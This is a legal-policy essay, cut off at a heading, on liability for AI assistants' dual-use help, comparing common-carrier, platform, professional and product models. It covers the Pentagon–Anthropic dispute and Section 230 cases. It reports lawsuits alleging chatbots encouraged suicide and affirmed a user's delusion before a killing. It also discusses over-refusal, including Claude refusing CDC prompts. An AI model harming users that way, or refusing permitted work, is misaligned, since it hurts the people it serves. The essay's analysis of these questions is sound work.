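# Should AI Assistants Be Regulated as Common Carriers or as Professionals with Duties?

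## What dual-use help is and who can be held responsible for it

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests and may also act for its user, such as by writing and running software. Much of what people want from it is dual-use help, meaning information or work that can serve both lawful and harmful ends. When a user uses that help to harm someone, the injured person may seek compensation from the company that provides the assistant, and the law has not settled what kind of business that company is. It might resemble a common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, which must serve all comers on equal terms and is generally not liable for what its customers do. Another possible model is the licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who needs a licence to practise and owes clients skill, loyalty and confidentiality.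 The company could also be compared to an online platform, a manufacturer or a chemical supplier.

### Why the wording of a request is poor evidence of its purpose

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. A parent arranging a cupboard and a manager writing rules for cleaning staff both need the answer. Someone who wants to hurt a housemate could ask in the same words, and the safety warning would tell them what to combine.

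Someone might also ask how to open a cheap padlock without its key. They may have lost the key, pick locks as a hobby, or want to know whether the lock is worth its price, but a burglar could ask the same question.

Software is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, which announces a scheme to give defenders early access to the company's strongest models, uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example. The only sign of ownership in the request is the word "my", which anyone can type, so the sender may be a programmer who plans to repair the flaws or an intruder who copied the code from somebody else and wants a way in.

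Asking users why they want information is of limited help, because liars can invent a reason and honest people often don't give one. Even a true reason can mislead. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a user who truthfully tells an assistant that he is a lawyer researching AI liability, receives information about suicide methods as part of that research, and then kills himself. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also watch for suspicious patterns of use and require proof of age or profession before it opens certain capabilities. These checks provide evidence about the user but don't make the request itself less ambiguous.

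### The four parties

The developer trains the model and sets its default behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), for example, describes the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its model, and Anthropic uses it in training. A deployer is a business that offers the model to users inside its own service, such as a shop's customer-help chat. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user makes the request. A third party is anyone else harmed by what the user does.

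Legislators sometimes draw these lines elsewhere. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, counts anyone who uses an AI system for "personal or commercial use" as a deployer, according to the text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website. Read literally, that includes the person asking about padlocks. The narrower sense, a business that offers the model to others, is more useful for assigning responsibility, because such a business can change how the model behaves and an ordinary user mostly cannot.

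Who should answer for an injury often depends on who had control of the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that gives a university a copy of its model, which the university trains further to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and a patient is misdiagnosed, the university may properly be liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would also hold the developer liable, unless the developer had some reason to suspect the university of carelessness. A developer loses control altogether once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone with modest skill can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor or correct what happens. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds suppliers of training data to the parties involved, and notes that dividing liability among so many is difficult.

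### Bad advice and misused good advice

Debates about AI liability often conflate two kinds of injury that have little in common. In one, the assistant gives bad advice that harms the user. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes a similar, older case involving a book. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost.

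In the other case, the advice is good but the user uses it to harm someone else. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

The distinction matters because the two harms need different remedies. Greater accuracy reduces the harm from bad advice but makes misused advice more effective. Warnings, too, can help with bad advice but not with misuse. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case over false statements generated by ChatGPT, the court gave weight to the company's disclaimers because a reasonable reader who had seen them would not have taken the output as fact. A warning that answers may contain errors does not protect the owner of the emptied wallet, who never saw it and whose attacker hoped the answers were right.

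Some of the most serious lawsuits don't fully fit either description. Families have sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged a user's suicide, and their complaints concern the system's conduct more than any factual error. Ramakrishnan also discusses a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which he kills her. The complaint in *First County Bank v. OpenAI* makes similar allegations. In Ramakrishnan's example, the victim is a third party, but the assistant plainly malfunctioned. A rule for such cases may not suit the padlock question, where the assistant did what it should do for nearly everyone who asks.

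### Negligence

Both kinds of injury fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a court can order compensation. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A claimant in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a user might learn from an assistant how to open a padlock and then steal tools from a neighbour's padlocked shed, and the neighbour might sue the developer.

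The neighbour must first show that the developer owed a legal duty of reasonable care to people in the neighbour's position. Judges decide whether that duty exists, usually for a whole class of cases at once, and they can find that it doesn't even when harm is foreseeable. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, gives the example of car dealers. Some of their customers will certainly drive badly, but courts have ruled that dealers need not check whether a customer has a valid licence.

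Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the usual test as an inequality in 1947: a person is careless who omits a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For an assistant, the burden of refusing includes the value of the answer to everyone who wanted it for a lawful purpose. With invented figures, if one padlock question in 100,000 leads to a theft of $2,000, the expected loss is two cents per answer. Refusal is then a reasonable precaution only if the average answer is worth less than two cents to the people asking. For a question that might help somebody make a weapon, P could be far smaller and the product still enormous.

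Causation has two parts. The neighbour must show that the theft would not have happened without the answer, which is hard if the thief could have watched a video on the same subject. The first part depends on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that the assistant gave the user beyond what other available sources offered. The link between the answer and the loss must also be close enough for a court to hold the developer responsible, and the thief's own choice to steal matters here.

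Damage is easy to establish when tools are stolen, but harder when the loss is money or distress, because negligence law protects against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan points out that a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may therefore have no negligence claim against anyone, and wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover such losses.

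### Strict liability, secondary liability and immunity

Strict liability lets an injured person win a claim without proving carelessness. In American law it applies mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. Even under this rule, the maker of a sound kitchen knife is not liable for a stabbing, because the knife has no defect.

Some scholars want strict liability for harm from advanced AI. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that such a general rule would lead developers to withhold useful help, because a developer would pay for all the misuse of a capability while other people enjoyed most of its benefits. The opposing view dates back at least to *Powell v. Fall*, an English judgment of 1880, which held that a dangerous machine should not operate if its earnings cannot cover the damage it does. Modern defenders of strict liability add that governments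 can subsidise useful AI separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive on any particular request, because the developer would still lose money by supplying code that might hurt someone, even if most requests for that code were innocent. That reply seems strong for everyday dual-use help, but weaker where a capability has few lawful users and could kill thousands.

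Secondary liability is liability for helping or encouraging another person's wrong. The usual form, aiding and abetting, requires more than having been useful to a wrongdoer. When families of terrorism victims sued Twitter over terrorists' use of its service, the US Supreme Court rejected the claim because it rested "less on affirmative misconduct and more on passive nonfeasance" (quoted in Tone). Tone contrasts a stranger who explains in general terms how a crime works with one who hears that you plan to rob a particular bank, coaches you through it and suggests where to hide the money. An assistant can do either, but it is much less clear whether its coaching would count as the developer's own knowing assistance, since the developer's employees may never have read the conversation.

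Unlike all of these, immunity bars a claim even if the claimant could prove every element. The best-known American example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of somebody else's content. Quinn Emanuel found that courts have so far handled most disputes over conversational AI without Section 230, under ordinary rules of product liability, negligence and defamation.

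### When the user commits a crime

A deliberate crime by the user may break the chain of causation. American lawyers call such an act a superseding cause, and English lawyers call it a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. The rule rests on the idea that a person who freely chooses to do wrong is responsible for the result, rather than those who carelessly made it possible.

Under an exception to this rule, a crime does not excuse earlier conduct that was careless because it risked that very crime. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and took the jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

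So liability depends a good deal on how precisely a developer must be able to foresee the crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a claim by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Tone, who writes for a free-speech organisation and opposes broad liability, argues more generally that a company whose model can discuss any subject has much less reason to expect a particular attack than the publisher of a guide to blowing up a named building. But leading developers have publicly pledged to reduce severe misuse, so they can hardly call misuse in general a surprise. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be indefensible never to hold developers liable for enabling misuse, but accepts that courts may need to limit the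 duty carefully.

### Five models and the present state of the law

Five competing models would provide more definite rules, and the padlock question shows fairly well how they differ. As a common carrier, the developer would have to answer it for every customer and would not be responsible for the burglary. As an online platform, it would be an intermediary, which hosts or passes on content made by others. It could answer or refuse as it chose, and would be immune from most claims over the content. As a licensed professional, it would have to use judgement about the person asking, and would face discipline or liability for falling below the profession's standard. As the maker of a product, it would be liable for injuries caused by a defect, so the neighbour would need to persuade a court that a correct answer about padlocks was a defect. As a supplier of controlled goods, it would have to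 carry out a customer check, also called know-your-customer or KYC, to establish who the buyer is and sometimes what the goods are for. Padlock advice would probably need no such check, though help with dangerous chemicals might.

A legal system could combine these. As of early December 2026, no legislature or top court appears to have put general-purpose assistants in a single category. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective and was last updated in August, lists one enacted federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. California has narrower statutes, including one that bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously and another that allows suits over certain injuries from companion chatbots. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided even whether software is a product or a service.

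Congress has several proposals before it. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products (Senator Josh Hawley, 2025, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A discussion draft would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). In September, Senate negotiators considered a narrower duty aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The draft closest to the neighbour's problem is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).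 Courts may act before Congress does, since eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought complaints against OpenAI in one October week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Nearly all of this case law is American, and some of its steps have no exact counterpart elsewhere. French law, for instance, starts from a general obligation to repair damage caused by one's fault and has no separate duty stage at which a judge can dismiss a whole class of claims. The European Union has gone furthest towards the product model. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems, and does not reduce the maker's liability for a defect when a third party contributed to the damage. But its preamble excludes information from the definition of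 "product". The directive therefore covers an assistant that malfunctions but may well not cover a correct answer about padlocks.

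## The case for treating assistants as common carriers

A business becomes a common carrier by offering its services to the public at large, which lawyers call holding oneself out to the public. In English and American law, a wagoner who hauled goods for a few chosen merchants was a private carrier and could turn away anyone else. If he advertised that he would take anybody's goods to the next town, he had to take them, as long as he had room and the customer could pay. In *Western Transportation Co. v. Newhall* (1860), the Illinois Supreme Court explained that a private carrier could set whatever conditions he liked because he had no obligation to carry anything. A common carrier had to accept the goods and deliver them safely, or pay for the loss.

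Customers could also insist on equal terms and reasonable rates. Congress wrote both rules into the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, after farmers and small merchants complained that railways gave secret discounts to favoured shippers. Congress extended this regime to the telegraph in 1910 and wrote a similar one for the telephone in 1934 (Reid, *Uncommon Carriage*, 2024).

For an AI assistant, a duty to serve could mean equal access or a duty to answer. Equal access would require the developer to accept every paying customer and give them all the same model, with the same refusals. A duty to answer would also forbid refusing lawful requests. Under equal access alone, a model could still refuse to tell someone who has lost the key how to open a padlock, as long as it refused everyone else too.

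### Lost goods, garbled telegrams and a leaking box

A common carrier was liable for lost goods almost as an insurer would be. It had to pay however careful it had been, unless something like an earthquake or an enemy army caused the loss. The Illinois judges added that it could not escape this liability by posting a notice.

Companies that carried messages faced much less liability. In 1887 Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, sent his agent a coded telegram in which "bay" meant that he had already bought. During transmission "bay" became "buy", and the agent bought about 300,000 pounds of wool. Primrose lost more than $20,000. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), the US Supreme Court let the company limit its liability to the price of the telegram because Primrose had not paid extra to have the message repeated back. The Court thought telegraph companies had to serve all customers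 alike but were not common carriers in the full sense.

Carriers had almost no liability for the content of messages. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a subscriber used his telephone line to play callers a recording that defamed a man named Anderson. Anderson complained to the telephone company, which left the line connected. New York's highest court rejected his claim because the company had only supplied the line and had not published the words. An AI developer would want this protection more than any other part of carrier status.

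Reid takes such inconsistencies as evidence that no coherent law of common carriage exists. He separates three questions that people often confuse: which businesses count as carriers, what rules they must follow, and whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government, permits those rules. In his view, calling a company a common carrier is "little more than a declaration of an intent to regulate". This is a good argument against thinking that the label alone would settle what an AI developer owes. It is weaker against a legislature that lists the duties it wants, though the legislature would still have to defend each one.

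Even the strictest carriers could refuse dangerous or unlawful cargo. In *Brass v. Maitland* (1856), an English court held that people who ship goods implicitly promise not to hand over anything dangerous without warning the carrier, which put the responsibility on the sender. American telephone companies do not have to listen to calls for illegal gambling information, but they must disconnect a line once a law enforcement agency notifies them in writing that someone is using it for that purpose.

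The main issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Nitro-Glycerine Case*, also called *Parrot v. Wells, Fargo* (1872), was whether a carrier must ask what is in a package. In 1866 the express company Wells Fargo accepted a box in New York for delivery to California. The Court noted that nothing about the box's appearance aroused suspicion. When it reached San Francisco, it was leaking something that looked like sweet oil. Employees took it to the company's offices and opened it with a mallet and chisel, which was the normal way to deal with a damaged package. The box exploded and killed the people around it. It contained nitroglycerine, which few people outside laboratories had heard of at the time.

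The owner of the building sued. Wells Fargo paid for the damage to the rooms it rented, but the Court held that the company owed nothing for the rest because it had not been careless. The test was how much care a prudent person would take if the whole risk were his own. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a carrier could insist on knowing the contents only if the package or the circumstances gave good ground for suspicion. Otherwise carriers would have to open every parcel and could not do business.

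This reasoning gives supporters of carrier status a good deal of help. It implies that a developer is not careless merely because it answers an innocent-looking question without interrogating the customer, and that it can still refuse a request that looks suspicious. But Wells Fargo could not see into the box, whereas an assistant has to process a request to answer it. The burden of looking, on which Field relied, has mostly gone. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The customer's purpose, however, stays hidden. Anthropic's version for national security customers is more like a sealed box, since it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

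The excuse also depends on ignorance of the danger. Congress passed a law on transporting nitroglycerine within three months of the explosion, and no carrier could plausibly have pleaded ignorance after that. A developer whose own tests show that its model gives some help with weapons is in much the same position.

### Why anyone wants a duty to serve

The modern argument starts from how few companies make the strongest models. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) counts three major suppliers of models to businesses (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and puts ChatGPT's reach at 900 million people. Many of those people rely on an assistant to do their jobs or to understand a diagnosis. Businesses build products on these models and can't easily switch, because they would have to test everything again with the new model.

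If all three companies refuse a certain kind of question, the effect for many people is close to a ban, although no legislature voted for it. The person refused may never learn the real reason and usually has nobody to appeal to. Companies also have reasons to refuse that have little to do with danger, such as fear of bad publicity or pressure from politicians. In the earlier padlock example, a developer may take the blame for one thief and get almost no credit for helping the other 99,999 people who asked. Most people would object if a telephone company cut off calls about locks, and supporters of a duty to serve see no reason to give an AI company more power than a telephone company has.

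There is some evidence that refusals get in the way of serious work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A small clinic with the same complaint would probably have waited longer for help.

Law professors Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh made the best-known version of this argument about social media, before chatbots were common. As Reid recounts, Candeub compared the power of search engines and social networks with that of internet providers, which net neutrality supporters wanted to stop from favouring some traffic. Volokh argued that large platforms had become more willing to exclude material that mattered to political debate, and that this could justify a ban on viewpoint discrimination. If the argument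 were applied to assistants, developers would give up control over lawful requests and in return would not be liable for what their customers do.

Competition among developers makes a new duty to serve everyone less urgent. Someone refused by one assistant can paste the question into another, or run a model whose weights are public. Besanson accepts that software for routing requests among several models makes switching easier, and that this gives suppliers less reason to mistreat customers. But the law doesn't strictly require a monopoly, since wagoners and innkeepers had plenty of rivals and still had to serve everyone. Competition also helps only if rivals refuse different things, which may well not happen if they fear the same lawsuits.

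### What the neutrality proposals would require

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It finds that a few companies dominate the lower layers and that some operate in several layers. Its remedies come from the law of networks and utilities. A government could stop a cloud company from owning a business that competes with its customers, require it to serve rivals on equal terms, or set up a public alternative. The duty of equal terms is mainly meant to prevent favouritism between businesses. A developer could still refuse to give instructions for making a bomb, as long as it did not use safety as a pretext for hurting a competitor.

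Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek focus on the model layer in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training a model is extremely expensive and serving one more user is comparatively cheap. They want competition authorities to stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the markets that depend on its model. They also want regulators to set standards for the most capable models, including on safety, privacy and non-discrimination. Because these standards cover safety, no separate safety exception is needed. This is nearly the opposite of a duty to answer, since a regulator could order a developer to refuse more requests.

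*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) makes the proposal closest to traditional common carriage. The proposal covers inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, which developers sell to other businesses through a programming interface. It would apply only to a supplier that meets three conditions: other businesses depend on its model and find it costly to switch, it competes with some of those businesses, and it can give them worse service without changing the price, for example by making them wait longer or holding back new features.

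A supplier of this kind would have three duties. It could not give its own products materially better service than it gives comparable customers. If its assistant chooses among outside tools, such as travel sites, it would have to keep records that auditors could check for favouritism. It would also have to offer similar customers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. To test for unequal service, auditors might compare response times over seven days and investigate a persistent gap of more than about 15 per cent without a documented reason.

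Besanson's later paper has the same main title and adds a mathematical model of when a supplier would gain by treating rivals badly. Suppose a developer sells access to its model and also sells its own writing app. If it slows down the service for rival writing apps, some of their users will move to its own app, but some rivals will give up and stop paying for access. Under the model's assumptions, the developer has a reason to discriminate when

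α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is the gain to the developer's own app, where α is how much an app's quality depends on the model, m is the developer's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the lost income from access fees, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly that probability responds to service quality, and q is the quality that rivals receive. So the temptation grows with the app's profits and shrinks if rivals can easily leave.

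Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all the conditions for regulation. One of those conditions is a measured gap in service, but Besanson calculates the gaps from assumed values, so a regulator would first have to do an audit to measure the actual gaps.

Besanson makes explicit exceptions for preventing abuse. The later paper also covers models that a developer releases only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer would have to publish its reasons, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and explain what would have to happen before a wider release. A genuine safety restriction that met these requirements would normally be acceptable.

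These proposals are versions of equal access, mostly for businesses, and none would give an individual user a right to an answer. A company that makes an app for locksmiths could benefit, but the proposals wouldn't help a locksmith whose question the model refuses to answer.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, came closest to testing a duty to answer. It began using special versions of Claude in March 2025, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it told the company to drop its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

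Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It believed Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, a reason that resembles a carrier's claim that it lacks the equipment for a certain cargo. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A common carrier could not have used that argument, because it amounts to saying that the law permits too much.

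The government's position was much like the general case for a duty to serve. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That would have imposed a clear duty to serve. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth chose the label, so the courts have not had to decide whether the government can force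 a developer to provide its model.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. But the judge noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

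The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. Under the statute in that case, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), an account on a small news site that quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

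Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", in a list that includes sabotage, must mean something deceptive, and that Congress never meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Bot Mutiny reports her warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full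 court would probably agree to rehear it because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The label at issue in that case remains in force. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

So far the dispute supports a duty to serve less than the phrase "all lawful uses" suggests. Even the government's allies have not argued that Anthropic had to accept the work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised the California decision for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, but accepted that a company may decline the government's business. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. Competition seems to have worked for this customer, but few customers can offer $200 million contracts or threaten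 to shut a supplier out of an entire sector. A private person who wants an assistant without restrictions has no comparable bargaining power.

### Whether an assistant carries anything

Unlike a telephone company, which transmits words that somebody else chose, an assistant composes its answers, and its developer has a large influence on them. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on that influence. Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch" and could not interfere with Claude once it was running on the military's systems. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not be expected to keep using an old one.

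Federal communications law makes much the same distinction. It defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", and treats companies as common carriers only when they offer that service. A service for "generating" or "transforming" information belongs to a separate category without carrier duties. An assistant seems to fit the second description very closely.

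The old test of whether a business holds itself out as serving everyone doesn't help much either. When the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear a net neutrality case in 2017, Judge Sri Srinivasan explained that the rules covered internet providers that offered customers neutral access to the whole internet, but not those that openly sold a filtered service. Leading AI developers publish usage policies that tell customers what they may not do, so they have never claimed to serve every lawful purpose. A court could hardly find that their own conduct had created a duty to answer, so Congress would have to create one.

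Supporters could say that a developer resembles a carrier because it only rents out access to a tool, while the user chooses the subject and writes the request. This argument supports equal access fairly well, but it does not justify a carrier's immunity. The New York telephone company escaped liability because another identifiable person had written the words, and Anderson could sue him. When an assistant writes something false and damaging, there may be no other author to sue. In that case, carrier status would protect the developer without the reason that justified protecting carriers.

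### Whether the First Amendment would allow it

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social networks could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan explained in the majority opinion that a company engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts for a feed, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. If that is protected, writing new text would seem to be protected as well.

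That inference isn't certain. The Court left open the case of a feed that responds only to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also asked whether the same protection applies when a company hands the decisions to an AI tool, since no human may have made an expressive choice. Nobody at a developer decides what a particular answer about padlocks will say, but employees do decide in some detail what the model should refuse, and those decisions look more like editorial policy than the individual answers do.

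*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) gives developers a second argument. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a website designer, Lorie Smith, to create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own expression and she disagreed with the message. A developer could say that a duty to answer would likewise force it to produce custom text it objects to. That argument is strong for political or moral questions but weaker for questions about padlocks, because a correct description of how a lock works expresses no opinion, and hardly any reader would take it as a statement of the company's beliefs.

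The Pentagon litigation could have clarified whether a model's refusals are themselves speech, but neither ruling appears to settle the question. In a June 2026 brief, the free-speech organisation FIRE and several other groups argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards (FIRE, 2026). The California court decided that the government had retaliated against the company's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

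Reid reports that Volokh answers the constitutional objection by arguing that companies have no First Amendment right to refuse to host other people's speech. There are precedents for this. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court let California require a shopping centre to admit students collecting signatures. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. The shopping centre and the law schools could still say whatever they liked, including that they disagreed with their visitors.

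A law might require a developer to accept a user's question, which is somebody else's speech, but the assistant's answer comes from the developer's own system. Volokh's 2021 essay, *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, itself distinguishes between hosting a post and recommending it, and accepts that platforms probably keep the right to decide what they recommend. An assistant's answer is closer to a recommendation, and arguably goes further because the system composes it. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, also argues that the First Amendment should protect AI output, partly because users have a right to receive it. That right restrains the government, so it could help a user challenge a law that banned an answer, but it doesn't oblige a private company to provide one.

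Volokh's argument works better for companies that supply computing power. A cloud company that rents computers to a locksmith running his own model is hosting in much the same way as the shopping centre, and a law could probably require it to accept him on the same terms as everyone else. A law might also be able to stop a developer from closing a customer's account because of the customer's politics. Forcing the developer to make its own model explain the padlock would need a different argument, which the hosting cases don't provide.

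## The case for treating assistants as online platforms

Online platforms in the United States have most of a common carrier's legal protection without its duty to serve the public. They can remove almost any content they choose, and they are generally not liable for what their users post.

Congress created the legal position of online platforms in 1996, after two rulings about early online services. In 1991 a federal judge in New York refused to hold CompuServe responsible for a libel, because the company had not reviewed what it carried. In 1995 a state judge treated Prodigy as the publisher of a libel on its message board, largely because Prodigy moderated its boards. A company that ignored abuse was therefore safer from lawsuits than one that fought it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act removed that penalty for moderating. One clause protects services that take material down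 in good faith, and another, 26 words long, protects them from liability for what they leave up. Most of the argument about AI concerns the second clause.

### Whose information it is

A company that relies on this clause must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that the information comes from "another information content provider". An assistant that people reach over the internet almost certainly meets the first condition. The second depends on what the claimant accuses the company of doing, and claims about a product's design sometimes don't treat the company as a publisher or speaker. The third is the hardest for AI developers to meet, because the statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

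Taken literally, "in part" would exclude nearly every website from protection, since they all format and arrange what users send. Courts have avoided that result by asking whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The best-known example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required people to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then matched them on the answers, which arguably broke housing discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had helped develop that content. The site remained protected for whatever users chose to write in a blank text box.

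A company can also contribute to content by working closely with the people who supply it. EZ Lynk sold a system for installing software on cars, including programs that defeat emission controls. Other firms wrote those programs, but the government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with some of them while testing its system. In 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this allegation was enough to defeat EZ Lynk's Section 230 defense at an early stage. Eric Goldman, a law professor, objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that every app store works with outside programmers to make their apps compatible. If the ruling stands, a business that built a lock-picking assistant with sellers of burglary tools would have similar trouble invoking Section 230.

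### Armslist

The protection has gone furthest in a case about guns. In October 2012 a Wisconsin court ordered Radcliffe Haughton to stay away from his wife, Zina, and barred him from possessing a firearm. A licensed dealer would have had to run a background check, so he looked for a private seller on Armslist, a classified-ads website for guns, and bought a pistol for cash. The next day he killed Zina and two other women at the spa where she worked, and then himself.

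Zina's daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, argued that Armslist had designed its site to suit buyers like Haughton. It let people search for private sellers only, didn't require an account, and gave users no way to flag a listing as illegal. In *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019) the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred her claims. The majority reasoned that a filter for private sellers has lawful uses, which made it a neutral tool and not a material contribution to an illegal sale. Section 230 applied even if Armslist knew, or intended, that people like Haughton would use the site.

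That is about as much protection as a supplier of dual-use help could hope for. A company's knowledge of the danger counts against it under ordinary negligence law but is irrelevant under this reading of Section 230. Armslist might have won even without that protection, since a federal appeals court rejected two later suits against it in *Webber v. Armslist* (2023) under Wisconsin negligence law.

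But Armslist did not write the advertisement. If an assistant had searched the site for Haughton and shown him the listings, its developer would have a fair claim to the same protection. If the assistant had also drafted a message to discourage the seller from asking questions, the developer would find it much harder to argue that someone else wrote the content.

### Why an assistant might qualify

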